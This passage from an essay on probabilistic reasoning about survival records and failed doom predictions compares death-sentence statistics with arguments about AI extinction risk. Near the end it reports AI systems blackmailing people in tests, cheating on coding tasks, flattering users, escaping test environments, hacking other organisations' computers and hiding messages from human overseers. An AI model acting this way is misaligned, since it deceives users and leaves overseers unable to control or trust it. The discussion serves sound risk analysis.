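The survival record can also affect the estimate of how likely the event is. Astronomers could calculate that probability for 2024 YR4 from its orbit, but for most threats, forecasters start from a reference class. The *reference class problem* is that any case belongs to many classes, whose frequencies may differ even when all are accurate.

The choice of reference class for the background risk makes little difference to the total. Counting from the origin of our genus gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. The highest typical rate that Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. With a 3% threat, the total is 3.00% on any of these figures and 3.01% on the most cautious limit of 1 in 14,000.

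The choice of comparison group can greatly change the estimated risk from the threat itself. Suppose the prisoner has an appeal pending. His country carries out 30% of its death sentences, this judge's sentences have led to a hanging in 19 cases out of 20, and two of the judge's four previous prisoners with a pending appeal were hanged. The prisoner's estimated risk is 30%, 95% or 50%, depending on which group he compares himself to. The last group resembles him most closely but has only four cases. The national figure is based on thousands of cases, but these include many from lenient judges. The mornings of his life, which he counted at the start, are the largest group and the worst guide to his risk.

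The same difficulty arises with a new technology that some people think could end humanity. A defender of the survival record might compare it with earlier inventions, none of which has done so. If he counts a thousand inventions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of being the first. If he counts only the ten most powerful, the rule gives 1 in 12. Most of the thousand, such as the bicycle and the zip, could never have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is no more informative than the prisoner's quiet mornings. If he counts only inventions that could have killed at least a large part of humanity, he may be left with nuclear weapons alone, and the rule gives 1 in 3.

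The 1 in 3 estimate is not very reliable, since it comes from a single case and a rule built for long runs. But a forecaster's starting probability determines how strong the further evidence must be. To reach even odds that the technology will end humanity, someone who starts at 1 in 3 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,002 needs a likelihood ratio of 1,001.

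## How far the sentence can be believed

The prisoner in these examples is usually 90% or 95% sure that he will hang, because the story gives him a judge who hangs people. Outside the story, anyone can check how often death sentences have been carried out and how often predictions of catastrophe have come true.

### From a death sentence to an execution

Most people sentenced to death in the United States have not been executed. Sun's *"Killing Time" in the Valley of the Shadow of Death* (2013), a note in the Columbia Law Review, reports that American courts sentenced 7,958 people to death between 1977 and 2011, of whom 1,277 (16%) had been executed by the end of that period.

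The chance that a sentence will eventually be carried out could be much higher, because many of those not executed were still on death row. The average time from sentence to execution had reached 16.5 years, so people sentenced in 2005 had barely begun to be at risk. The leukaemia trial cut off after one year had the same weakness. Dividing one year's executions by that year's new sentences doesn't give a reliable estimate either. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) reports 47 executions and fewer than 25 new death sentences in 2025, which would make the rate almost 200%.

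Many prisoners leave death row without being executed. In 2011, when 43 were executed, another 24 died of natural causes or suicide. Courts have exonerated more than 200 since 1973, and President Biden commuted the sentences of 37 of the 40 people on federal death row.

A prisoner with an execution date is in much more danger. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026) lists 61 dates set for that year. By 3 December, 40 had ended in an execution, 19 had lapsed and two were still to come. So 68% of the 59 settled dates led to an execution.

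States varied widely around that average. Texas carried out all nine of its scheduled executions on the dates set, while Ohio carried out none of its eight and Pennsylvania none of its three. In January, Death Penalty Focus' *Eighteen executions are scheduled this year, beginning this month* (2026) warned that the six dates then set in Ohio were unlikely to hold, because the state could not obtain the drugs. Relying on the national average would have made an Ohio prisoner far too pessimistic and a Texas prisoner too hopeful.

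Once the prisoner is in the execution chamber, he will almost certainly die. In *When Executions Don't Kill* (2025), Sarat, Morgan-Canales and Gemme cite a study by the campaign group Reprieve of 1,407 executions between 1976 and 2023, which found only five that officials had called off partway through. Sarat and his co-authors count eight Americans since 1945 who entered the chamber, went through part of the procedure and came out alive. The eighth was Thomas Creech, aged 73, whom Idaho tried to execute on 28 February 2024. By the official count, staff tried eight times to find a usable vein before giving up.

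Two more people survived execution attempts in 2026, both in Tennessee. In May, officials abandoned Tony Carruthers's execution because they could not set up a second intravenous line. Equal Justice Initiative's *Tony Carruthers Suffers Torturous Botched Execution Attempt in Tennessee* calls him the ninth survivor by Sarat's count. On 30 September, Christa Pike received two doses of a lethal drug and lived. The director of the Death Penalty Information Center said nobody had survived the drugs before, according to The Korea Times' *Tennessee governor halts executions after Christa Gail Pike survives lethal injection attempt* (2026).

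| What the prisoner knows | Record | Share executed |
|---|---|---|
| A court sentenced him to death | 1,277 of 7,958, 1977–2011 | 16% so far |
| He has a date | 40 of 59, 2026 | 68% |
| He has a date in Ohio or Pennsylvania | 0 of 11, 2026 | 0% |
| He has a date in Texas | 9 of 9, 2026 | 100% |
| He is in the chamber | 40 of 42, 2026 | 95% |
| He is in the chamber | 1,402 of 1,407, 1976–2023 | 99.6% |

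At the rate in the last row, the chance of two or more failures among the 42 attempts in 2026 would have been only about 1%. Tennessee's procedure was probably worse than average. International Business Times UK's *Governor Bill Lee Halts All Tennessee Executions* (2026) reports that the doctor responsible for Carruthers's intravenous lines also oversaw the attempt on Pike.

Lawyers for Creech and Pike had warned that the executions might go wrong. Idaho called the concerns about Creech "patently absurd" the day before its staff failed to find a vein. Hardly any executions fail, which supported the state's view. But Creech was old, and Reprieve later found that the odds of a botched execution rise by 6% with each year of the prisoner's age. At that rate, the odds for a man of 73 are nearly six times those for a man of 43. Most executions of old men still succeed, so the lawyers' warning could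 be reasonable even if failure was unlikely.

### When the date passes

Being alive on the thirty-first is good news for the prisoner, but how good depends on why nobody hanged him. In the earlier example, his belief in the sentence fell from 90% to 8% only because real sentences were almost always carried out on time. If about a third of them miss their date, as American ones do, his belief falls only to 75%.

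The 19 execution dates that lapsed in 2026 show why confidence in the sentence should stay high. Only one of those prisoners, Charles Burton of Alabama, had his death sentence commuted. Ohio gave all eight of its prisoners new dates in 2029. James Duckett of Florida survived his March date but was executed on a second date in July, and Jeffery Lee of Alabama survived his June date but was executed in September.

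Sarat and colleagues recount that Louisiana was due to hang Lonnie Eaton on 4 February 1921, but the sheriff forgot. Eaton's lawyer argued that his client was now legally dead and should go free. The state's attorney general replied that the death sentence remained in force until somebody carried it out. In 1947 the US Supreme Court likewise let Louisiana try again to execute Willie Francis, who had survived its electric chair.

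A forecast can fail in the same two ways. If someone predicts a famine by 1980 and none comes, either no famine was coming or the forecaster had the wrong year. As with the prisoner's schedules, the missed date is weaker evidence against a theory that didn't specify a year.

### The argument from failed predictions

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful case for doubting predictions of doom. He dates popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, a "nuclear winter" caused by smoke from burning cities, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution or global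 warming. Civilisation has outlasted all these predictions so far.

He doesn't conclude that the next warning must be false, and he accepts that people should judge each one on its merits. His main argument is about how such warnings arise:

1. Scholars describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. They are often right about this.
2. Some of them describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they openly admit.
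3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats.
4. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is going from "possible" to "soon". He also thinks modern Western societies are eager for these stories, so a warning can attract famous supporters and a large audience even when its argument is missing important steps.

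This is a better argument than "they have always been wrong", as a likelihood ratio shows. If a society produces alarming, expert-backed warnings about as often when it is safe as when it is in danger, hearing one is hardly any evidence of danger, even before anyone has had time to see whether the warnings were false.

People often put the argument more crudely. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared fears about AI with ancient fears of fire, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing and the Catholic Church the printing press. These examples suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. Fire, writing and printing are on the list because they turned out well. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could list airships, leaded petrol and asbestos. David made the same mistake when he looked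 for centenarians to test a diet.

A fair test would involve collecting warnings before looking up their outcomes, and separating warnings of extinction from warnings of lesser harm. Some Victorian doctors feared that the speed and shaking of trains would drive passengers mad. They were wrong, but their mistake is poor evidence about people who predict extinction, because the doctors predicted a lesser harm. A single false alarm also proves little, since everyone already knew that false alarms happen.

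### Replies to the argument

The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* responds to the dismissal of people worried about AI as "doomsday prophets". It accepts that the record of failed predictions is some evidence against a new one, but calls this evidence weak. Three of its seven replies directly address that record.

One reply is that a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and nobody would be alive afterward to record it. That explains why there are no successes on the list, but the failed predictions still count as evidence. If ten independent threats had each carried a 90% chance of killing everyone, humanity would almost certainly not be here, and Thomas's argument about survivors gives people good reason to count their survival against the 90% figure. The reply doesn't apply to smaller disasters. Plenty of people would have been left to record a famine that killed a tenth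 of the world, so the absence of one in the 1970s is ordinary evidence against those who predicted it.

Another reply, which the post credits to Connor Leahy, is that the "blast radius" of technology keeps growing. A sword can do more harm than a club, and a nuclear arsenal far more than either. If this continues, some technology will eventually be able to destroy everyone. Palladium accepts the trend and says we are surely closer to such a technology than people were in 1918, but that the trend can't show whether it is five years away or five hundred. Both sides therefore agree that old false alarms don't make the future safe. The trend also makes the oldest false alarms less relevant, because people could not have destroyed the world in 1930 but may be able to now.

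In his reply about experts, Will Petillo challenges the claim that the record is bad. He says that most predictions of doom have been religious, and that the few with broad support from relevant scientists have usually described real dangers. His examples are the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, which he thinks people averted or reduced by acting on the warnings. He counts the fear that population would outgrow the food supply as a failed prediction, though not strictly one of doom. Petillo admits that he compiled the list from memory and that his verdicts are partly subjective. The list also has only four cases, and the thinning of the ozone layer, though harmful, would probably not have ended humanity. Still, it shows that a disaster that never happened may have been a real danger.

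Suppose Burton's lawyer had told him in February that he would die on 12 March unless the governor stepped in. The governor commuted the sentence on 10 March. It would be absurd to call the warning a false alarm, because the lawyer had predicted Burton's death only if the governor did not step in.

The arithmetic is the same for a warning about pollution. Suppose a scientist says that a disaster is 90% likely if nobody acts and 5% likely if governments clean up. They clean up, and the disaster doesn't happen. She gave that outcome a 95% chance, so it is almost no evidence against her theory. She can't claim it as a success either, because people who saw no danger also expected no disaster. Finding out who was right would require looking at places that didn't clean up, or testing the chemistry directly.

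### Which failures count

Some of the predictions in Palladium's list were properly tested. Baldwin's war came, with the bombing he had feared, and killed about seven percent of Europe's people, but it did not destroy European civilisation. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s, but neither happened that decade. These failures are strong evidence against the methods behind the predictions.

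The nuclear predictions, by contrast, are untested, because no large nuclear war has taken place. The peaceful years since 1945 are evidence about how often such wars start, but not about what one would do to the climate, just as the prisoner's mornings before the thirtieth are not evidence about what will happen on the thirtieth.

Landau-Taylor has better evidence against nuclear winter. He points out that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied. These fires may not have been similar enough to burning cities to settle the question, but they tested the mechanism, which counting apocalypses that never happened would not have done.

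Pollution belongs in a third group, since he says himself that rich countries solved much of the problem by requiring filters, treatment plants and cleaner processes. The warnings may have exaggerated the danger, but we can't tell from the outcome by how much.

### What ten false alarms show

Even when a danger could have struck and nobody prevented it, a false alarm counts less against a cautious forecaster than against a confident one, as with the election pundit. Suppose someone issues ten independent warnings, each giving a 5% chance of disaster. If every figure is right, the chance that all ten pass harmlessly is

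0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So ten warnings from a perfectly reliable forecaster would all be false alarms 60% of the time. If each warning had given a 90% chance, the probability of ten false alarms would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

The table compares such a forecaster with a sceptic who thinks there was never any danger. A listener initially considers the two equally likely to be right. The last column gives the number of harmless outcomes that would favour the sceptic by at least ten to one.

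| Chance given in each warning | Chance that all ten pass harmlessly | Belief in the forecaster after ten | Harmless outcomes needed for ten-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% | 230 |
| 5% | 60% | 37% | 45 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 90% | 0.00000001% | practically 0% | 1 |

Ten 5% warnings that came to nothing are not a good reason to dismiss the eleventh. Such warnings should come to nothing nineteen times out of twenty, and they can still be worth acting on, just as it can be worth insuring a house that probably won't burn down. But the forecaster can't expect much credit for them, because her record so far looks much like that of someone who invents dangers.

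Ten false alarms, each issued with 90% confidence, discredit the 90% figure, but they don't show that the source will always be wrong. He might be an exaggerator who says 90% whenever the true risk is about 5%. Suppose a listener initially considers three possibilities equally likely: his warnings are accurate, he exaggerates like this, or the dangers are imaginary. When she hears the first warning, she should put the risk at about 32%. Ten false alarms almost rule out the possibility that his warnings are accurate, but leave a 37% chance that he exaggerates. If he then issues an eleventh warning with 90% confidence, she should put the risk at about 1.9%, which is far lower but would still be an alarming chance of human extinction.

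These calculations treat the warnings as independent, and often they are not. Prisoners who knew about the drug shortage could have expected Ohio's eight dates to fail together. Ten forecasts may also all rest on one theory. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a theory that implies ten disasters, and none happens. He had given that outcome a 10% chance, whereas ten independent forecasts at 90% would have implied a chance of one in ten billion. Someone who began with even odds between him and the sceptic should still give him about 9%.

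The same point limits how far one group's failures count against another group. If Ehrlich's famine forecasts failed because he underestimated farmers, that is a reason to distrust other forecasts that underestimate farmers, but it is much weaker evidence against an astronomer's forecast. Landau-Taylor tries to connect the cases through the public demand for stories of doom. To the extent that this demand explains why people believe a warning, the earlier failures count against that warning too.

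### Evidence that does not depend on the judge

A record of false alarms should lower the probability that people give a new warning before they look at the reasons for it, but it doesn't weaken reasons that are independent of that record. None of the judge's five earlier sentences was carried out, so Laplace's rule gives the sixth a 1 in 7 chance, or odds of 1 to 6. Suppose the prisoner then sees carpenters building a gallows. If that is twenty times as likely when a hanging is planned as when none is, the odds become 20 to 6, and he should now put his chance of hanging at 77%.

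If the judge's last twenty sentences had all led to a hanging, the prisoner would have started at 95% and ended at 99.8%. The judge's record changes the starting probability, but the gallows multiplies the odds by twenty in both cases.

That changes if carpenters also built a gallows before each of the five sentences that came to nothing. The prisoner would then know that the prison builds gallows whether or not a hanging follows, and another one would hardly worry him. So when a new warning arrives, it matters whether the same kind of evidence also accompanied the false alarms. Vivid scenarios, elaborate graphs and eminent supporters accompanied many of them, and Palladium is right to give these little weight by themselves. *Memetic Judo #1* gives more weight to the support of leading researchers, which is justified only if real dangers have attracted such support more often than imaginary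 ones. Petillo's four examples are too few to establish that. Astronomers tracking an asteroid don't need to settle this question, because they can measure the asteroid's position again the next night.

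## Applying the analogy to advanced AI

The warning that advanced AI could end humanity resembles a conditional death sentence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) divide the warning into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, for instance because scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful.

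The first premise describes a *threshold event*, a development before which a given danger cannot strike. The second premise is the sentence.

| In the story | In the argument about AI | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | Extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity | It is a disputed theory, not an announced decision |
| The judge | The arguments and experts behind the warning | Nobody has built such an AI before, so they have no record of earlier cases |
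| The date | The threshold event | Nobody knows when it will come, or whether it will |
| The quiet mornings | Years without an AI catastrophe | People are already using weaker AI systems |

Unlike the prisoner, people can avoid the threat, by choosing not to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a researcher's reply to a philosophy blogger, stresses that it predicts doom only if someone builds superintelligence. It objects to people who give a low probability of disaster partly because humanity might stop in time. A prisoner who could cancel his hanging by signing a form would probably survive, but only because he would probably sign.

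### Which quiet years count

If the danger begins only at a threshold, surviving the years before it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The chess computers of the 1990s did humanity no harm, but we would expect that whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous. Claim (a) then applies to AI as it does to the prisoner with a known date.

The best-known case for such a threshold is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it on the first try.

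Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can find and fix faults.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, quiet years do count, because systems in the middle range could already have done serious harm. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three theories: AI is harmless, AI becomes dangerous gradually, or AI becomes dangerous suddenly at a threshold. She thinks that if the danger were gradual, today's systems would have had a 70% chance of causing a major disaster by now. On the other two theories they would have had no chance. After a record with no such disaster,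 her beliefs are:

- **Harmless:** 43%, up from 33%.
- **Gradually dangerous:** 13%, down from 33%.
- **Suddenly dangerous:** 43%, up from 33%.

Her total belief that AI is dangerous has dropped from 67% to 57%, so she has some reason to feel safer. But most of the danger is now of the sudden kind, which gives less warning.

AI clearly meets only the first of the three conditions for setting the survival record aside, that the threat is new. Whether it could have struck earlier depends on the threshold, and people disagree about how good the independent evidence is.

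### Can ordinary evidence settle the question?

The 2026 essay on non-canonical probabilities is pessimistic about settling this question. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because each new measurement of the orbit moves everyone towards the same answer. The essay contrasts this with two ways of thinking about superintelligence. One, which the essay associates with Yudkowsky, compares building superintelligence to steering an asteroid towards the Earth. The other, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

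Another year without a catastrophe can't show which framework is better, and other news may even widen the disagreement. The essay's example is an AI that discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One side might see a new weapon and become more worried, while the other might see a way to repair the flaws and become less worried.

The commenter who brought up the Moon-sized meteor thought this was far too gloomy. He argued that people can learn a great deal about AI from what they already know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, just as the inhabitants of his planet could rely on physics. Disagreements about AI are usually about how these things work, and he thought an ideally patient reasoner could resolve them with the evidence available today.

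The essay's author replied that the amount of evidence doesn't matter if none of it favours one theory over another. Everyone on the threatened planet agrees about gravity and only needs to know the meteor's path, whereas with AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Two theories can explain everything seen so far equally well and still make different predictions about what a superintelligence would do.

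That is true of some pairs of theories, but many theories about AI also include claims about the present, such as how reliably training shapes a system's behaviour. The author replies that theories come in parts, so a pessimist whose claim about the present fails can replace that part and keep the prediction of disaster. But he should then be less confident in that prediction. Suppose he gives disaster a probability of 40%. Half of that comes from a theory that implies today's systems will be impossible to correct, and the other half from a theory that implies nothing about today's systems. If it turns out that people can correct them, the first theory is ruled out, and his probability of disaster falls to 20/80, or 25%.

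The essay suggests that the two sides look for a warning sign and agree in advance on what it would mean. One of its examples is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power without human help. In the analogy, carpenters building a gallows would be useful evidence, provided everyone agrees beforehand that a prison is more likely to build one when it intends to hang somebody.

### When worry should rise

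Some people grow more worried about AI each time a better system comes out. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when this is reasonable. He shows that a rational person can often predict which way her beliefs will move, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. Many people believe she never can, since she could immediately make any change she predicted.

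He gives an example that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of death at the start is

0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

She will probably reach the one-mile point and see no sign, and her risk will then be 10%. She can't simply adopt the 10% now, because there is also a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her risk will drop to zero:

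0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

So she should expect to become more worried, even though she expects to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in the same position. For her, the reassuring sign would be something like a long halt in AI progress, and her worry should increase as the years pass without one.

But it should increase only a little, and Carlsmith found that his own estimates broke this rule. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if such an AI arrived. When he imagined facing a machine that could outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He concluded that the 5% had been too low and soon more than doubled it.

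People should expect at most a 1 in x chance that their estimate of a risk will later grow to x times its present size. If a sceptic puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that he will one day put it at 10%, those future cases alone contribute 2%, so his estimate should already be at least 2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster and expect to become more hopeful.

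Carlsmith says people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth. The reader with the waterfall example objected that each mile without a waterfall can mislead the traveller. Both are right. Suppose a traveller is 90% sure that there is a waterfall somewhere in the next thirty miles, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. If the river does have a waterfall, the traveller has an even chance of finding it in the first fifteen miles and becoming certain. Otherwise, their confidence falls to 82%. The average of these two outcomes is 91%, slightly closer to the truth than before. But on rivers with a waterfall, half of travellers are further from the truth by the halfway point, and one in thirty will keep moving away from it until the last mile.

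The same reader described someone who thinks AI will probably stop improving before it reaches human level, but will certainly kill everyone if it doesn't. Each year that AI keeps improving makes the safe outcome less likely, so she should be more afraid at the end of those years, even though she has survived them.

### The charge that nothing could refute the warning

Barnett and colleagues' main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that their theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and not about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

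Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie example shows that a theory can fit the facts and still be unlikely. But it doesn't establish how likely a theory was to begin with. People trust a colleague's baking because they know a great deal about colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, but nobody has similar experience of superintelligence.

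In the discussion below his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, the researcher argued that some true theories predict no early evidence. Suppose someone had claimed, before the telescope was invented, that other planets have moons. Nobody could have seen any, whether or not they existed. A listener would have been right to doubt the claim because it seemed unlikely from the start, but the lack of sightings did not make it less likely. The researcher accepted that a lack of evidence does count against a theory that predicted there would be some. If someone had predicted that every AI as capable as today's chatbots would be obviously sociopathic, it would be fair to point out that today's chatbots aren't.

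A sceptical reader replied that anyone who believed in the moons at that time would just have been lucky. He added that if the leading expert on a theory writes a book about it without offering convincing evidence, that is a reason to think the theory false. This is reasonable if the expert would probably have had better evidence were the theory true, but on the researcher's view there might be little evidence before superintelligence arrives even if the theory is true. That defence explains why quiet years wouldn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support the theory. Similarly, a listener who gave the moons a 1% chance should have stayed at 1% until somebody built a telescope.

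In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite early evidence for their theory. They list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively, and say their theory predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit human-like motives better than alien ones. Whoever is right, these cases can support the theory only if their absence would have counted at least slightly against it.

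In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI break this rule by saying he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning that evidence could increase his concern but only theoretical arguments could reduce it. The researcher who answered Bentham's Bulldog comes close to the same mistake when he says that tests already show AI systems misbehaving, but that he would not believe the systems were safe even if they had passed.

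He could defend a milder version. Suppose that a dangerous system has a 5% chance of misbehaving in a particular test and a safe one has a 0.5% chance. Misbehaviour is then ten-to-one evidence of danger and raises a 50% belief that the system is dangerous to 91%. Good behaviour lowers that belief only to 49%, because most dangerous systems would pass too. So someone can rationally be alarmed by a failure and hardly reassured by a pass, but a pass must still be some evidence of safety. Fifty independent passes would be ten-to-one evidence of safety. They would be much weaker evidence if a dangerous system behaved well in all fifty for the same reason, such as being too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

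### What current systems show

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes the ultimate question, whether AI will wipe out humanity, from proximate ones that researchers can already investigate. During the COVID pandemic, for example, doctors could measure how many patients went to hospital before they knew what share of all infected people would die. With AI, researchers can study when systems deceive people and how often current safety methods fail. The answers can change beliefs about extinction, though how much depends on how similar future systems will be to current ones.

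Some of this evidence is reassuring. Barnett and colleagues point out that AI systems became far better at following instructions between OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-5, because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. But the researcher replying to Bentham's Bulldog thinks that no existing AI has the right values, and that today's systems look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong.

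The incidents of 2026 provided more worrying evidence. AI systems got out of the closed environments where developers were testing them, broke into other organisations' computers and sent each other messages that they hid from their human overseers. None of this came close to threatening human survival, but it showed that AI systems could get around controls their developers had relied on.

The incidents also bear on how much warning people will get. Bentham's Bulldog reached his estimate of the risk by multiplying the chances that five safeguards would each fail:

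0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The 0.4 is the chance that people fail to stop AI in time after it does something frightening. If near misses never led anyone to stop it, the result would be 6.5%. The incidents of 2026 made companies and officials take more interest in safety but did not lead to the worldwide ban he had in mind. They were also much milder than the near misses he imagined, so they don't show what people would do after a serious one.

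His critic also objects to the method. People can make almost any disaster look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. They can also make disaster look likely by splitting survival into steps. Someone who guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. That guess assumes the risk is the same every year, just as the prisoner wrongly assumed it was the same every morning.

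### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a blogger who writes about AI, has published his estimates in enough detail to show what changed them. In June 2025 he put the chance that AI would doom humanity at 2.76%. He soon revised one of his inputs, which raised the estimate to 3.38%. Shapira's interview with him, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, links to the post under that figure. By August 2026, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, his estimate was about five times as high.

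Robins lists reasons why AI might not doom humanity and gives each a probability. He combines these probabilities into what he calls his inside view, which was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. Only three of the probabilities changed between the two years. For each, the last column shows what the inside view would have been if he had changed only that one.

| Reason for hope | 2025 | 2026 | Inside view with only this change |
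|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | 42.0% |
| Greater intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 42.0% |
| People would detect and stop a rogue AI | 20% | 30% | 34.1% |

Over the past year, he became more worried because AI progressed faster and because AI systems did things they themselves described as wrong. But those incidents also gave him more hope that dangers will appear gradually and that people will respond. He says the past year has disproved the idea that AI could jump from harmless to deadly. That goes too far, because although small incidents are more likely if the danger grows gradually, they don't rule out a sudden jump later.

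Most of the increase in his final estimate came from a change of method. In 2025 he had multiplied the inside view by three discounts: 0.75 because humanity has survived earlier predictions of doom, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed calm. Together they reduced it by 91%. If he had kept these discounts in 2026, the new evidence would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%. (He had also applied them to the probability, although likelihood ratios multiply the odds. Done correctly, the 2025 calculation would have given 5.1%.)

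In 2026 he dropped the first and third discounts and replaced the second with a weighted average, in which superforecasters count for 60% and his inside view for 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins gives two reasons for dropping the discount for past survival. The first is that most earlier prophets of doom knew little science, whereas leading AI researchers are among those warning about AI. He thinks the right comparison is with other fields whose own experts warned of extinction, and that nuclear weapons are the only other example. The second is the anthropic shadow, which Thomas gives good grounds to reject. The first reason justifies reducing the discount, though perhaps not removing it. If Robins had kept the 0.75, his estimate would have been about 13%.

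Other forecasters have become less worried. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* lowers its estimate from 5% to 1%, and a commenter could not see how the reasons given accounted for that change. Such figures are easier to check when an author shows which evidence changed which number, as Robins does.

### A sentence without a date

The threshold event has no set date, and recent forecasts of its arrival span decades. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines human-level AI as AI that can do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

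This is closest to the prisoner with an unknown date. Of Alexander's hundred tickets, 25 are for the years up to 2027, 25 for 2028 to 2034, 25 for 2035 to 2045, and the last 25 are for later dates or blank. If 2034 ends without human-level AI, half the tickets are gone, and the chance that it arrives by 2045 drops from 75% to 50%. The prisoner's risk for the next day kept rising because his tickets were spread evenly, but Alexander's are spread more thinly over later years, so the chance of arrival within a year is close to 5% at the start of both 2028 and 2035.

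To forecast disaster, suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI would cause a catastrophe soon after it arrived. The risk of catastrophe by 2045 is then 15%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2034, the risk falls to 10%, but if it arrives in 2030, the risk rises to 20% at once. So when nobody knows the arrival date, quiet years beforehand provide some reassurance about whether human-level AI will come soon, but they don't change the 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe once it came.

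People can also see how close AI is getting to the threshold, so the date matters less to them than it does to the prisoner. If AI had almost reached human level by the end of 2034, it would be foolish to feel safer just because the year had passed.

Forecasters also spread the risk of catastrophe over decades. According to Robins, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters in May and June 2026 about the chance that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Their median answers were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The implied risk is roughly 0.04% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.03% a year after that. If no such catastrophe has happened by 2050, these forecasts imply a risk of about 1.5% for the rest of the century.

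Robins suspects that superforecasters underestimate AI. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This is good evidence that they underestimated how fast AI would improve, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the danger, since someone can expect very capable AI and still think it will be safe.

Surviving until 2050 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view over Robins's. Robins's inside view gives humanity a 58% chance of avoiding doom by then, and the superforecasters give it a 99% chance of avoiding the lesser catastrophe they were asked about. If neither happens, the evidence favours the superforecasters by about 1.7 to 1, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely would still give Robins's a 37% chance of being right.

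It may also be hard to tell when the dangerous moment has passed. The prisoner knows when noon on the thirtieth has passed, and he can revise his belief in the sentence at once. But an AI that can do most office jobs might still be too weak to overpower humanity, or an AI might become strong enough to do so before it can do those jobs. If people can't agree on when AI crosses the threshold, they won't agree on which years without a catastrophe tested the prediction.
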